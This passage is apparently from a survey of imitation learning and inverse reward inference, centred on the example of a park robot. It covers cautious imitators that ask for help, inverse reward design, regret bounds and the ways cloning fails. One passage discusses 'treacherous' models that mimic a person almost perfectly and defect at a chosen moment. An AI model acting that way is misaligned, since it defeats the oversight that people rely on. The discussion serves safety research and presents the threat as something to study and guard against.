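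The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the weight shifts toward the models that gave that action a high probability. At each step, the imitator then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number chosen by the designers.
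2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

If $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the probability of asking is

$$\theta(h) = 1-\sum_a \min_{\pi \text{ plausible}} \pi(a \mid h).$$

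Suppose two models of the person in the park are still plausible. They make nearly the same predictions about the fork in the path but opposite predictions about the lawn.

| Situation | First model | Second model | Imitator acts alone | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in the path | short 70%, long 30% | short 60%, long 40% | short 60%, long 30% | 10% |
| Wheel on the lawn | turn back 95%, cross 5% | turn back 5%, cross 95% | turn back 5%, cross 5% | 90% |

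If both models gave the short branch a 70% probability, the imitator would never ask at the fork, even though it couldn't predict which branch the person would take on a given day. It asks when the models' probabilities differ, and the person's own randomness doesn't trigger a question.

A more typical Bayesian imitator would average the two models, and with equal weights it would cross the lawn half the time. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even keeping a reinforcement learner close to a Bayesian imitator doesn't reliably keep it close to the trusted person.

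### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among the plausible ones. If the true model's prior weight is $w$, the probability that it always does is at least $1-\alpha/w$. Setting $\alpha$ to a thousandth of $w$ makes this at least 99.9%. The lowest probability among the plausible models then can't exceed the true one, so the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses. Together, these give any action a probability of at most

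$$(1+\theta(h))\,\pi_d(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi_d$ is the demonstrator's policy. If the person would never drive into the pond, the imitator won't either, even on its first day and in a part of the park that it has never seen.

Events that the demonstrator would rarely cause are harder to control, because the factor $1+\theta$ compounds over many steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that is extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the environment responds to both in the same way. Unlike Ross and Bagnell's bound, theirs doesn't assume a limit on how bad a mistake can be. But their bound on the imitator's risk falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, so it still allows a one-in-a-billion accident to become far more likely.

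### What the questions cost

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore also limit how often it asks. If there are $|A|$ possible actions and $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite over an endless run, so the probability has to fall toward zero, but the imitator may never stop asking entirely. If the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

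Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients by choosing yes or no for four features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. Clients quit for good once it became clear that the recommendations didn't fit their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the demonstrator made only about 4% of the recommendations.

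The theorem guarantees much less than this. With the test's value of $\alpha$, $10^{-14}$, and equal prior weights on all the models, the right-hand side of the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$. The left-hand side couldn't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, even if the imitator asked at every step. The low number of questions is therefore an empirical result that the theorem doesn't explain. The test was also easy, because the list of models included the true demonstrator and every model on it had the same simple form.

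A realistic list of models of a person would be far longer, and the bound could grow quickly with the list's length. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, so doubling the number of equally likely models multiplies it by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

A critic commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, described a case in which the imitator has to ask the demonstrator many times. The imitator has $N$ models, one of them correct, and faces $N$ decisions. At every decision, one model disagrees with all the others. Usually the lone model is wrong, but at one decision it is the correct one, and following any of the others would lead to the same catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask all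 $N$ times.

Cohen found this case far-fetched. He expected that an answer from the demonstrator would usually eliminate a large share of the wrong models, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of $N$. The critic agreed that this would happen for a while, but worried about treacherous models that copy the person almost perfectly and go wrong only at a chosen moment. Nearly every question would fail to eliminate such models. If one of them took 100 fewer bits to write down than the correct model, there could be around $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) treacherous models simpler than the correct one.

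Cohen thought the correct model would probably be shorter than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to calculate what the person would do and also decide when to stop doing it. The critic replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, because it may generate the subroutine instead of storing it. Another participant sketched a different algorithm for a simplified, deterministic case. If treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$ and the correct model has at least $\delta$, the algorithm needs roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)+\epsilon/\delta$ questions. The number of questions then depends mainly on the ratio $\epsilon/\delta$, and the participants disagreed about how large that ratio would be.

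The proof also requires the list to include a model that describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. If every plausible model wrongly predicts that the person would cross the lawn, the robot crosses without asking. Engineers can train several neural networks and have the system ask when their predictions differ. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a method of this kind made an imitator more robust. But networks trained on the same recordings may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

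A robot already rolling toward the pond may not have time to wait for a person's answer. In a research agenda on unfamiliar situations, Plaut suggests that a system should act cautiously when it detects one, for example by asking for help or taking a safe fallback action. For a robot with one wheel on the grass, the fallback might be to stop. The person in the recordings never stopped there, so the designers would have to decide for themselves that stopping is safe.

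## The case for acting on a goal only as far as the data support it

The imitator that asks for help acts alone only where its models of the person agree. A machine that infers the person's *goal* can follow the same rule. Along with its best guess at the reward, it keeps the other rewards that explain the recordings about as well, and it holds back where they disagree. In the park, all of these rewards are consistent with walking along the pavement to the kiosk, but they disagree about the grass, so the robot shouldn't cut across the lawn just because its best guess allows it.

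The robot can still plan its way back to the path, as in ordinary IRL. Proposals for this third view differ mainly in how they make the robot more cautious when the inferred rewards disagree.

### A reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a reward that an engineer, Alice, writes by hand. She wants her robot to reach a target quickly and expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards short routes and scores dirt above grass. After deployment, the robot comes to lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximizes this reward may drive straight in.

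Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants, which she made with a particular training environment in mind. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward the better it makes the robot behave *in that environment*, by her own true standards:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\middle|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right).$$

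Here $\tilde w$ is the list of feature weights that Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the list she meant, $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\phi(\xi)$ gives the total of each feature along a route $\xi$. The constant $\beta$ sets how good she is at writing rewards.

In an environment without lava, the lava total is zero on every route, so the lava weight in $w^*$ drops out of the formula. Alice would have been just as likely to write this reward whether she thought lava was worth −100 or +100. A robot that works backward from her reward with Bayes' rule learns about dirt and grass, but its beliefs about lava do not change.

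The same reasoning applies to a reward that a machine infers from recordings, so a reward fitted to the walk in the park is evidence only about pavement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues even use IRL to approximate their method. The robot computes how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, then proceeds as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of that behavior.

### Turning doubt into caution

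A robot that maximizes expected reward uses only the average of its candidate rewards, so uncertainty about lava doesn't keep it out. If lava is as likely to be good as bad under those candidates, the average is zero, and the robot drives through the lava to save time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and plan for the worst of them in each cell of the map:

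$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\;\min_{w\in\text{sample}} w^\top\phi(s).$$

At least one sampled reward gives lava a very low value, so the planner gives every lava cell a very low score. The sampled rewards differ less about dirt and grass, so caution matters less there. Using a single worst reward for the whole route worked much less well, probably because one sampled reward then had to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

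*Inverse Reward Design* tested the method on small maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the reward as written drove into it. In a harder version, the cautious robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell and a reward fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, but it still avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors that always agreed in training gave different readings for some cells, one indicating the target and the other indicating grass. The robot that followed the reward as written went to those cells, while the cautious one found a target that both sensors indicated.

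An experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) resembles the robot's problem on the lawn. An agent on a small grid can cut through one tile of unknown reward or go around it, and the demonstration is consistent with either choice. Planning with the average reward gives the shortcut a value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the agent cuts through. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around. If the detour's value stays at about 5.2, subtracting slightly more than one standard deviation would change the decision. The designers have to choose how many standard deviations to subtract, because the demonstration doesn't determine it.

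### Three ways to choose among rewards

A policy's *regret* under a given reward is how much less it earns than the best policy for that reward. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they use the feasible set. Some pick one reward from it and plan as if it were correct. Others minimize the largest regret under any reward in the set, and others minimize the average regret, weighting each reward by a prior.

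Suppose that the robot with a wheel on the grass can go back to the path or cross the lawn, and that two rewards explain the recordings equally well. They give the two plans these values:

| Plan | If grass is harmless | If crossing ruins the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the path | 6 | 6 |
| Cross the lawn | 10 | −10 |

A robot that picks one reward crosses or goes back depending on which one it happens to pick. A robot that minimizes its worst-case regret goes back, because its regret could reach 16 if it crosses but at most 4 if it goes back. A robot that minimizes average regret needs probabilities. If it gives the ruined lawn a 10% chance, crossing has an average regret of 1.6 and going back has 3.6, so it crosses. It would go back only if it put the chance above 20%. That probability comes entirely from the prior, and more recordings of the same walk wouldn't change it because both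 rewards explain them equally well.

Lazzati and Metelli find fault with all three approaches. Picking one reward is often too optimistic, and in earlier experiments the resulting policies failed to generalize. Guarding against the worst case can be too conservative and is hard to compute. It also requires the designers to limit the rewards, because otherwise some reward in the feasible set can make any policy's regret arbitrarily large. They prefer averaging over rewards as a compromise, but object to the usual prior.

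*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) lets designers choose how much weight to give the expected return and how much to give the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst few percent of the candidate rewards. In the example, crossing has an expected return of 8 but averages −10 over the worst 10%, while going back earns 6 on both measures. The robot would cross only if the designers put at least 89% of the weight on the expected return. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions, and reports that it outperformed leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous.

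### What the average reward rewards

Minimizing average regret is the same as planning with the average of the feasible rewards, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *centroid*. This average depends on the prior. Although the usual prior gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1, they prove that it can favor some policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

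Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left toward one room or right toward three, and only the room it ends up in matters. If each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times out of four, so this prior implies that the demonstrator will probably turn right.

Lazzati and Metelli replace it with a prior that limits the values of states and actions instead of the rewards themselves. In the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, every deterministic policy then gets equal weight, although this may not hold in a changed environment. The centroid also becomes very simple. If the person always acts optimally and there are $A$ possible actions, their algorithm gives

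$$\hat r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the person took } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the person visited } s \text{ but never took } a \text{ there},\\ 1/A & \text{if the person never visited } s.\end{cases}$$

The robot has five actions (four directions and standing still), so each step on the lawn earns 0.2. Each step along the path earns 1 if the robot does what the person did there. Crossing the lawn in 40 steps would earn 8, while taking two steps back to the path and following it for 38 would earn 38.4, so the robot goes back. But each step on a flower bed also earns 0.2, so the robot would drive over one if that were the quickest way back to the path.

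For a Boltzmann-rational person, an action's reward under the centroid is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the person's most likely action. At the fork, the short branch gets 0 and the long branch gets $\ln(0.3/0.7)\approx-0.85$. The theorem behind this formula assumes that the person visits every state, so it doesn't cover the lawn, and the algorithm uses a low default there. If the designers set the smallest allowed probability to 1%, every step on the lawn gets about −4.6, which gives the robot a strong reason to leave.

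In both versions, the robot earns reward for repeating the person's actions, and the kiosk has no special importance. Lazzati and Metelli found the same thing in simulations. They reversed the arrow actions on a 10 by 10 grid, so that "left" moved the agent right, and planned with the centroid. The resulting policy was similar to the one that matched the demonstrator's occupancy as closely as the new grid allowed, and under both policies the agent tried to replay the recorded actions.

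Averaging over everything the person might have wanted therefore mostly reproduces imitation, with a planner added. This helps after a slip, when the robot can return to the old path, but it helps less when the park's managers have dug up the path and the robot needs to know why the person was walking there. Lazzati and Metelli mention earlier work in which a closely related reward could produce errors in new environments. Their own method so far works only when the states are few enough to list in a table.

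### A penalty for untried actions

Designers can also build caution into the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who each fall short of the best possible behavior by at most a stated amount. Many useless rewards fit such data, including a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal.

Their remedy is a *coverage penalty*. Let $v(s)$ be an upper estimate of what the machine can earn from state $s$ onward. For every state-action pair that no demonstrator tried, they require

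$$v(s)-\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big)\ge\delta.$$

The expression in large parentheses is the action's estimated value. The constraint keeps it at least $\delta$ below the state's estimated value, so an untried action can't tie for best. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy that spends a share $m$ of its discounted time on untried state-action pairs falls short of the best policy by at least $\delta m-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest shortfall stated for any demonstrator. With an optimal demonstrator and $\delta=0.05$, a route that spends 40% of its discounted time on the lawn falls short by at least 0.02, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 1.

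This discourages a robot on the path from planning a shortcut. It gives less guidance to a robot that is already on the lawn, where every action is untried. Each further step there carries a penalty of at least $\delta$, which favors leaving soon. But $\delta$ is only a minimum, so a reward that satisfies the constraint could still penalize the two steps back more than the whole crossing. The penalty also comes from a decision to treat what people didn't do as something they had reason to avoid, rather than from evidence that the lawn is bad. Kim and colleagues' main experiments tested a different part of their framework, a rule for selecting one reward from the feasible set, so the case for the penalty rests mostly on the proof.

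### How much the robot could be losing

Before a hospital robot lifts a patient out of bed, its owners would want to know how far its policy might fall short of what the demonstrator wanted. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates this as follows:

1. Sample many reward functions in proportion to how plausible the demonstrations make them.
2. For each one, calculate the regret of the policy under review.
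3. Sort the regrets and go far enough up the list to be confident of having passed a chosen percentile.

The largest regret among 59 independent samples is an upper bound on the 95th percentile of regret with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%.

Brown also derives an absolute worst-case bound, but considers it too pessimistic because it may depend on a reward that the demonstrations make extremely unlikely. His percentile bound needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. If the percentile bound is too high, the robot can request more demonstrations before it acts. But calculating this bound, like fitting a reward, takes a lot of computation.

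In the lawn example, crossing has a 95th-percentile regret of 16, compared with 4 for going back, so by this bound crossing is riskier. At the 85th percentile, crossing has a regret of zero, because the 10% chance of ruining the lawn lies beyond the cutoff. The designers' choice of percentile therefore determines which disasters the bound leaves out. If the bound is too high because of the lawn, the robot needs demonstrations on the lawn, since more walks along the path wouldn't lower the bound.

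### When caution stops the robot

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids things its owner would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If everything around it were unfamiliar, it might not act at all.

Whether the robot freezes depends on the reference point used in worst-case planning, which counts as zero under all the candidate rewards. A planner that maximizes expected reward doesn't need one, because adding the same amount to the reward of every option doesn't change its choice. If the designers use the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there whenever the candidates disagree strongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results with the average features of the training routes, which makes the robot fall back on behaving as it did in training. They think this worked because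 the test maps were so similar to the training maps. The test maps had only 5% lava, so there was usually a familiar way around it.

The robot on the lawn has no familiar route back to the path. If the designers count standing still on grass as no safer than driving on it, worst-case planning favors the two steps back to the path, because that keeps the time on the grass short. If they give standing still a reward of zero, the robot stays where it is, perhaps on the flowers. The designers can't tell from the recordings which is right, so they have to decide, just as they had to decide whether stopping was a safe fallback for the cautious imitator.

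The robot could also ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be the key to using this kind of uncertainty well. That would solve the problem of the pot of gold, but only if someone is available to answer.

### When every candidate is wrong

Disagreement among rewards protects the robot only if at least one of them is roughly right about the danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to perform well unless the prior assigns some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, so if the only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's color, probably no set of weights would represent what Alice wants.

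One of the Lavaland tests shows how this can happen. The robot classified every cell as dirt, grass or target, and its candidate rewards used only those labels. Both the literal and the cautious robot did worse than they did with raw measurements. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it as a target. All plausible rewards were higher for targets, so the cautious robot had no reason to avoid lava that was mislabeled as a target.

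A park robot whose camera system labels all ground as either pavement or grass could make the same mistake with a freshly dug flower bed, which is flat and brown and might be labeled pavement. Pavement is acceptable under every candidate reward, so the robot would drive across the bed without stopping. Brown's bound would also be low, because it covers only rewards that can be built from the given features, and it relies on the Boltzmann model of the person. A coverage penalty based on those labels would fail too, since the robot would count the flower bed as ground that people had already walked on.

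## How cloned policies fail, and whether an inferred reward is the cure

The case for inferring the reward depends on two overstated claims. The first is that a clone's small errors soon carry it out of the demonstrated states, where it fails. The second is that an inferred reward prevents this. Cloning can handle long tasks better than the quadratic bound suggests. In the tasks it handles worst, a machine that knows the right reward can do equally badly if it has never observed the effects of its own actions.

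### How many recordings a long task needs

The clone in the park that slipped at 1% of its steps and never came back spent 37 steps in 100 off the path. That calculation took the error per step as given, but engineers can't set it. They can decide how many walks to record. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out how a clone's losses depend on the number of recorded walks as the task gets longer.

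The argument, like the one for the quadratic bound, is easiest to follow when the person always takes the same action in a given state. The clone and the person then follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of walks that contain a disagreement is the same whichever of them is walking. The engineers can therefore estimate that share from the recordings alone.

Suppose the engineers choose among a million candidate policies, one of which is the person's own. A candidate that disagrees with the person somewhere in at least 1% of walks has at most a $0.99^n$ chance of matching every step of $n$ recorded walks. After about 1,700 walks, there is less than a 5% chance that any such candidate still matches all the recordings. If none does, any policy the engineers pick that matches the recordings will disagree with the person in fewer than 1% of walks. Even if each disagreement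 ruins the whole walk, the average loss is under 1 step on a 100-step walk. With the same number of recordings, the average loss on a 200-step walk is under 2 steps, so this bound doubles while the older one would quadruple.

For a clone trained on the usual log-probability score, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_d)-J(\pi_{\text{clone}})\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

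Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi_d$ is the demonstrator's policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $R$ is the maximum total reward in a run. The horizon $T$ appears only through $R$. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 otherwise, the length of the walk makes no difference. If it can receive up to 1 at every step, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Earlier work had achieved linear growth for general policy classes only with methods like DAgger, which repeatedly query the demonstrator for corrections. Foster and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this rate for every class of policies, even if it can query the demonstrator and has access to the transition model.

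They tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated figure that walks by moving its joints, and on BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In each, one neural network supplied the demonstrations and another learned to copy it, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. They rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator earned about 1 in total at every run length. The clone's shortfall then depended little on run length in Walker2d and shrank slightly as runs got longer in BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more data.

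### What the good result assumes

In both of those tasks, the clone had the same network architecture as the demonstrator, which ensured that the right policy was among the candidates. This is impossible when the demonstrator is a person. Foster and colleagues note that if the best available candidate still errs at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the guarantee for the simplest form of cloning, which counts mismatched actions, again contains a term $RT\varepsilon$. With a reward at every step, this gives the quadratic bound. Cloning on log-probability avoids the extra factor of $T$ only if some candidate comes close to the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs, which is a much stricter condition.

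The candidate policies must also share parameters across time, so what the clone learns at one step applies at the others. With a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the horizon and the penalty returns. Most networks already meet this requirement because they use the same weights throughout a run. But a longer task can still need a more complicated policy. When Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to close sequences of brackets in the right order, its losses rose with the length of the sequence. In a simple driving game, losses rose slightly as the task got longer. The size of the demonstrator's weights, a rough measure of its complexity, grew a lot in the bracket task and only a little in the driving game. This fits their explanation that longer tasks can need more complicated policies, but doesn't prove it.

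A person who acts at random, as at the fork in the park, calls for a different bound. Its main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the person's random choices affect the reward. If the two branches are equally good, the fork adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. If they differ in value by 10, it adds $0.7\times0.3\times10^2=21$. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows with the square of the horizon again, and asking the demonstrator for corrections doesn't help.

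Corrections can still help for a reason unrelated to the task's length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first choice follows a very intricate rule, but a simple second move repairs a wrong first choice. A clone has to learn the intricate rule, while a learner that can ask for corrections can skip it and learn the repair from a handful of runs. They call the example somewhat contrived, but recovery in the park is a little like this, because learning to steer back onto the pavement is much easier than learning never to leave it.

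All of these bounds compare the clone with the person in the environment where the person made the recordings. If wind sometimes pushed the person onto the grass, the recordings include the way back, but if a dog pushes only the robot, the bounds don't apply. The bounds hold because the clone rarely leaves the demonstrated states, so a clone can satisfy them without having learned how to return.

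### When actions are continuous

Counting the walks with no disagreement works for choices like "left" or "right", but a steering angle can take any value, so a clone that steers 12.1 degrees where the person steered 12.0 has already disagreed. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for a simple class of smooth functions, $n$ examples can bring the typical error down to about $1/n$, but in the worst case the chance of an exact match stays at zero. How well the clone performs then depends on whether its small errors die out or grow.

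They can grow exponentially, even in a system that looks very forgiving. Simchowitz and colleagues consider *stable* systems, in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, as with a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. The system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The imitator is "simple", meaning that its average action varies smoothly with the current state and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can get its error on the demonstrator's states down to about $\epsilon_n$ with $n$ recordings, but every method that produces a simple imitator has, on at least one problem in the family, an expected loss of at least

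$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the imitator's response can be. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, although the loss stops growing once it reaches the second term.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. We can think of each system's two coordinates as a vehicle's position along a recorded direction and its sideways error. The demonstrator has no sideways error after the first step, so the recordings don't show how the vehicle responds to steering when it has one. Let $a$ be the strength and direction of the imitator's response to sideways error. For one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies the error by $1.5+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.875$ in the second.

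| Imitator's response $a$ | Sideways error in the first system | Sideways error in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | multiplied by 0 | multiplied by −2.375 |
| 0.875 | multiplied by 2.375 | multiplied by 0 |
| −0.3125 | multiplied by 1.1875 | multiplied by −1.1875 |

The demonstrator knows which system it is in and cancels any error in one step. The same correction in the other system more than doubles the error at each step. The best compromise still increases the error by 19% per step, to about 31 times its original size after 20 steps.

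Both systems are stable on their own, so doing nothing would be safe. But the first is stable only because its two coordinates act on each other, and copying the demonstrator along the recorded direction cancels that effect. An imitator that copies well in the demonstrated states therefore destabilizes the first system.

In simulations of this construction, policies trained by ordinary cloning got worse at controlling the system during training, even as their error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. The construction is a worst case, so it doesn't show that robots usually behave this way. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its clone showed no such growth.

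### Escaping the worst case

The lower bound depends on the imitator being simple, and many modern robot policies are not. Some use *action chunking*, where the policy selects several actions and executes them before observing the state again. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react to its own errors, so the system's natural stability can shrink them. In the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, policies with action chunking avoided the exponential growth.

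A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, also did better than ordinary cloning. This may be because it can choose between different corrections, where a simpler network would average them. In the table, a policy that picks −1.5 or 0.875 at random has a 50% chance of cancelling the error at each step. After 10 steps, the error remains in only about 1 run in 1,000, though in that run it is enormous. Simchowitz and colleagues offer this as an informal picture and don't show that real diffusion policies work this way.

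Recordings that cover a wider range of states also help. If the demonstrator's states are spread out enough at every step, and the demonstrator can steady the system, a smooth clone's loss is provably at most proportional to the horizon times its training error, plus a small term for states at the edges of the data. Adding random noise to the demonstrator's commands is one way to get such recordings, which would also contain the recoveries that ALVINN's drivers rarely showed.

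None of these policies solves the problem in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system has many dimensions and is unstable without control, errors can double at each step whatever kind of policy the learner returns, even one that remembers the full history.

### What the reward can't supply

These lower bounds limit what any method can learn from the recordings alone, so they apply not only to cloning but also to an IRL method that infers a reward from the recordings and computes a policy without trying anything out. They apply even to a learner that is given the true reward, because the cost function is the same in every problem in the family. The reward penalizes sideways error, but it doesn't specify which way to steer to correct it. A sailor who wants to go straight has the same problem if he doesn't know whether the boat steers with a wheel or a tiller, which turn it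 in opposite directions.

Simchowitz and colleagues explain that if the imitator knew the system's dynamics, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, and its errors would no longer compound. It would not need to infer a reward, although finding such a policy might take a lot of computation.

A brief trial can also supply the missing information. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, one policy takes an action, observes how the error changes, identifies which system it is in, and cancels the error from then on. The policy's designers gave it the goal of cancelling the error, and it learned how to do so from the trial.

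To recover, a robot therefore needs a goal and some knowledge of what its actions do, and an inferred reward provides only the goal. When the robot has just slipped off the path, the goal is easy to identify because the recordings already show where the person walked. DAgger gets the robot back without any reward. A planner with the right reward but a wrong model of how the robot's wheels move on grass could steer it deeper into the lawn.

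Researchers disagree about IRL partly because they define it differently. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes IRL as an approach in which the learner observes the consequences of its own actions during training. On that definition, practice is part of IRL, so any advantage over cloning includes the benefit of practice. But the paper proves that in the worst case, without further assumptions, no efficient IRL algorithm learns a policy that competes with the demonstrator's. A robot may then have to try far too many actions before it learns to behave well. Efficient algorithms do avoid compounding errors under a structural condition that the paper calls reward-agnostic policy completeness.

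### Practicing until the visits match

Occupancy-matching imitation makes do with a very modest aim, which is to spend time where the person did and do what the person did there. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator's output $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy and not from the person. The policy and the discriminator play against each other:

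$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{D}\;\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]+\lambda H(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The policy earns $-\log D(s,a)$ at each step, and the term $\lambda H(\pi)$ encourages it to keep varying its actions. On the pavement, where the robot and the person are about equally common, $D$ is about 0.5 and a step earns 0.69. On the grass, where only the robot ever goes, $D$ might be 0.99 and a step earns 0.01. A robot that crosses the lawn in 40 steps then earns 0.4, while one that takes two steps back and follows the path for 38 earns about 26. Steering back therefore earns more, even though the recordings contain no example of it, and the robot learns how by trial and error.

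This works only where the robot practices. As training continues, the robot visits the grass less often, so the discriminator gets fewer examples from there. The frozen policy keeps whatever recovery habits it learned, but it cannot work out new ones if someone moves the path.

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested cloning and GAIL in this situation. In its eight tasks, a simulated robot on a flat surface pushes colored blocks or drives to a marked region. Each method got 10 demonstrations per task, all from the same starting arrangement, and GAIL practiced in that arrangement. The researchers then changed one aspect of the scene at a time. A score of 1 means perfect performance and 0 means no better than doing nothing.

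| Test | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Objects shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Completely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Different colors | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Different shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores are averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty, so modest gaps between the methods don't mean much. GAIL held up a little better when objects moved slightly, as one would expect if practice teaches a policy to handle small deviations. Both methods mostly failed in a completely new layout. With new colors, GAIL's average was lower than the clone's.

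GAIL learned through interaction, but it had no lasting reward to optimize in the new scenes. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, which infers explicit reward weights, but couldn't get it to perform well on most of the tasks. The benchmark scores therefore show that a frozen policy can fail in a new scene even if it learned through interaction, but they don't establish whether a robot that inferred the right goal and made a new plan in each scene would have done better.

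### What failure looks like

Outside the demonstrated states, the robots in this benchmark usually behaved in a patterned way rather than at random. In one task, Toyer and colleagues found that the robot drove through much the same forward arc wherever it started. In others, it sometimes drove to one side of a block that had moved slightly. When a color was unfamiliar, a robot might freeze or head in the wrong direction. When the target region had moved, robots that saw the whole surface from a fixed camera often spun in place or got stuck in a corner, while those with a camera centered on themselves tended to turn until the target was straight ahead and then drive to it.

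The fixed arc is the easiest failure to explain. Every demonstration of a task began from the same arrangement, so a policy could do well by memorizing a movement and ignoring the blocks. Slightly shifting and rotating the training images made cloning less prone to this. Changing the colors in the images did little, though one might expect it to help with new colors.

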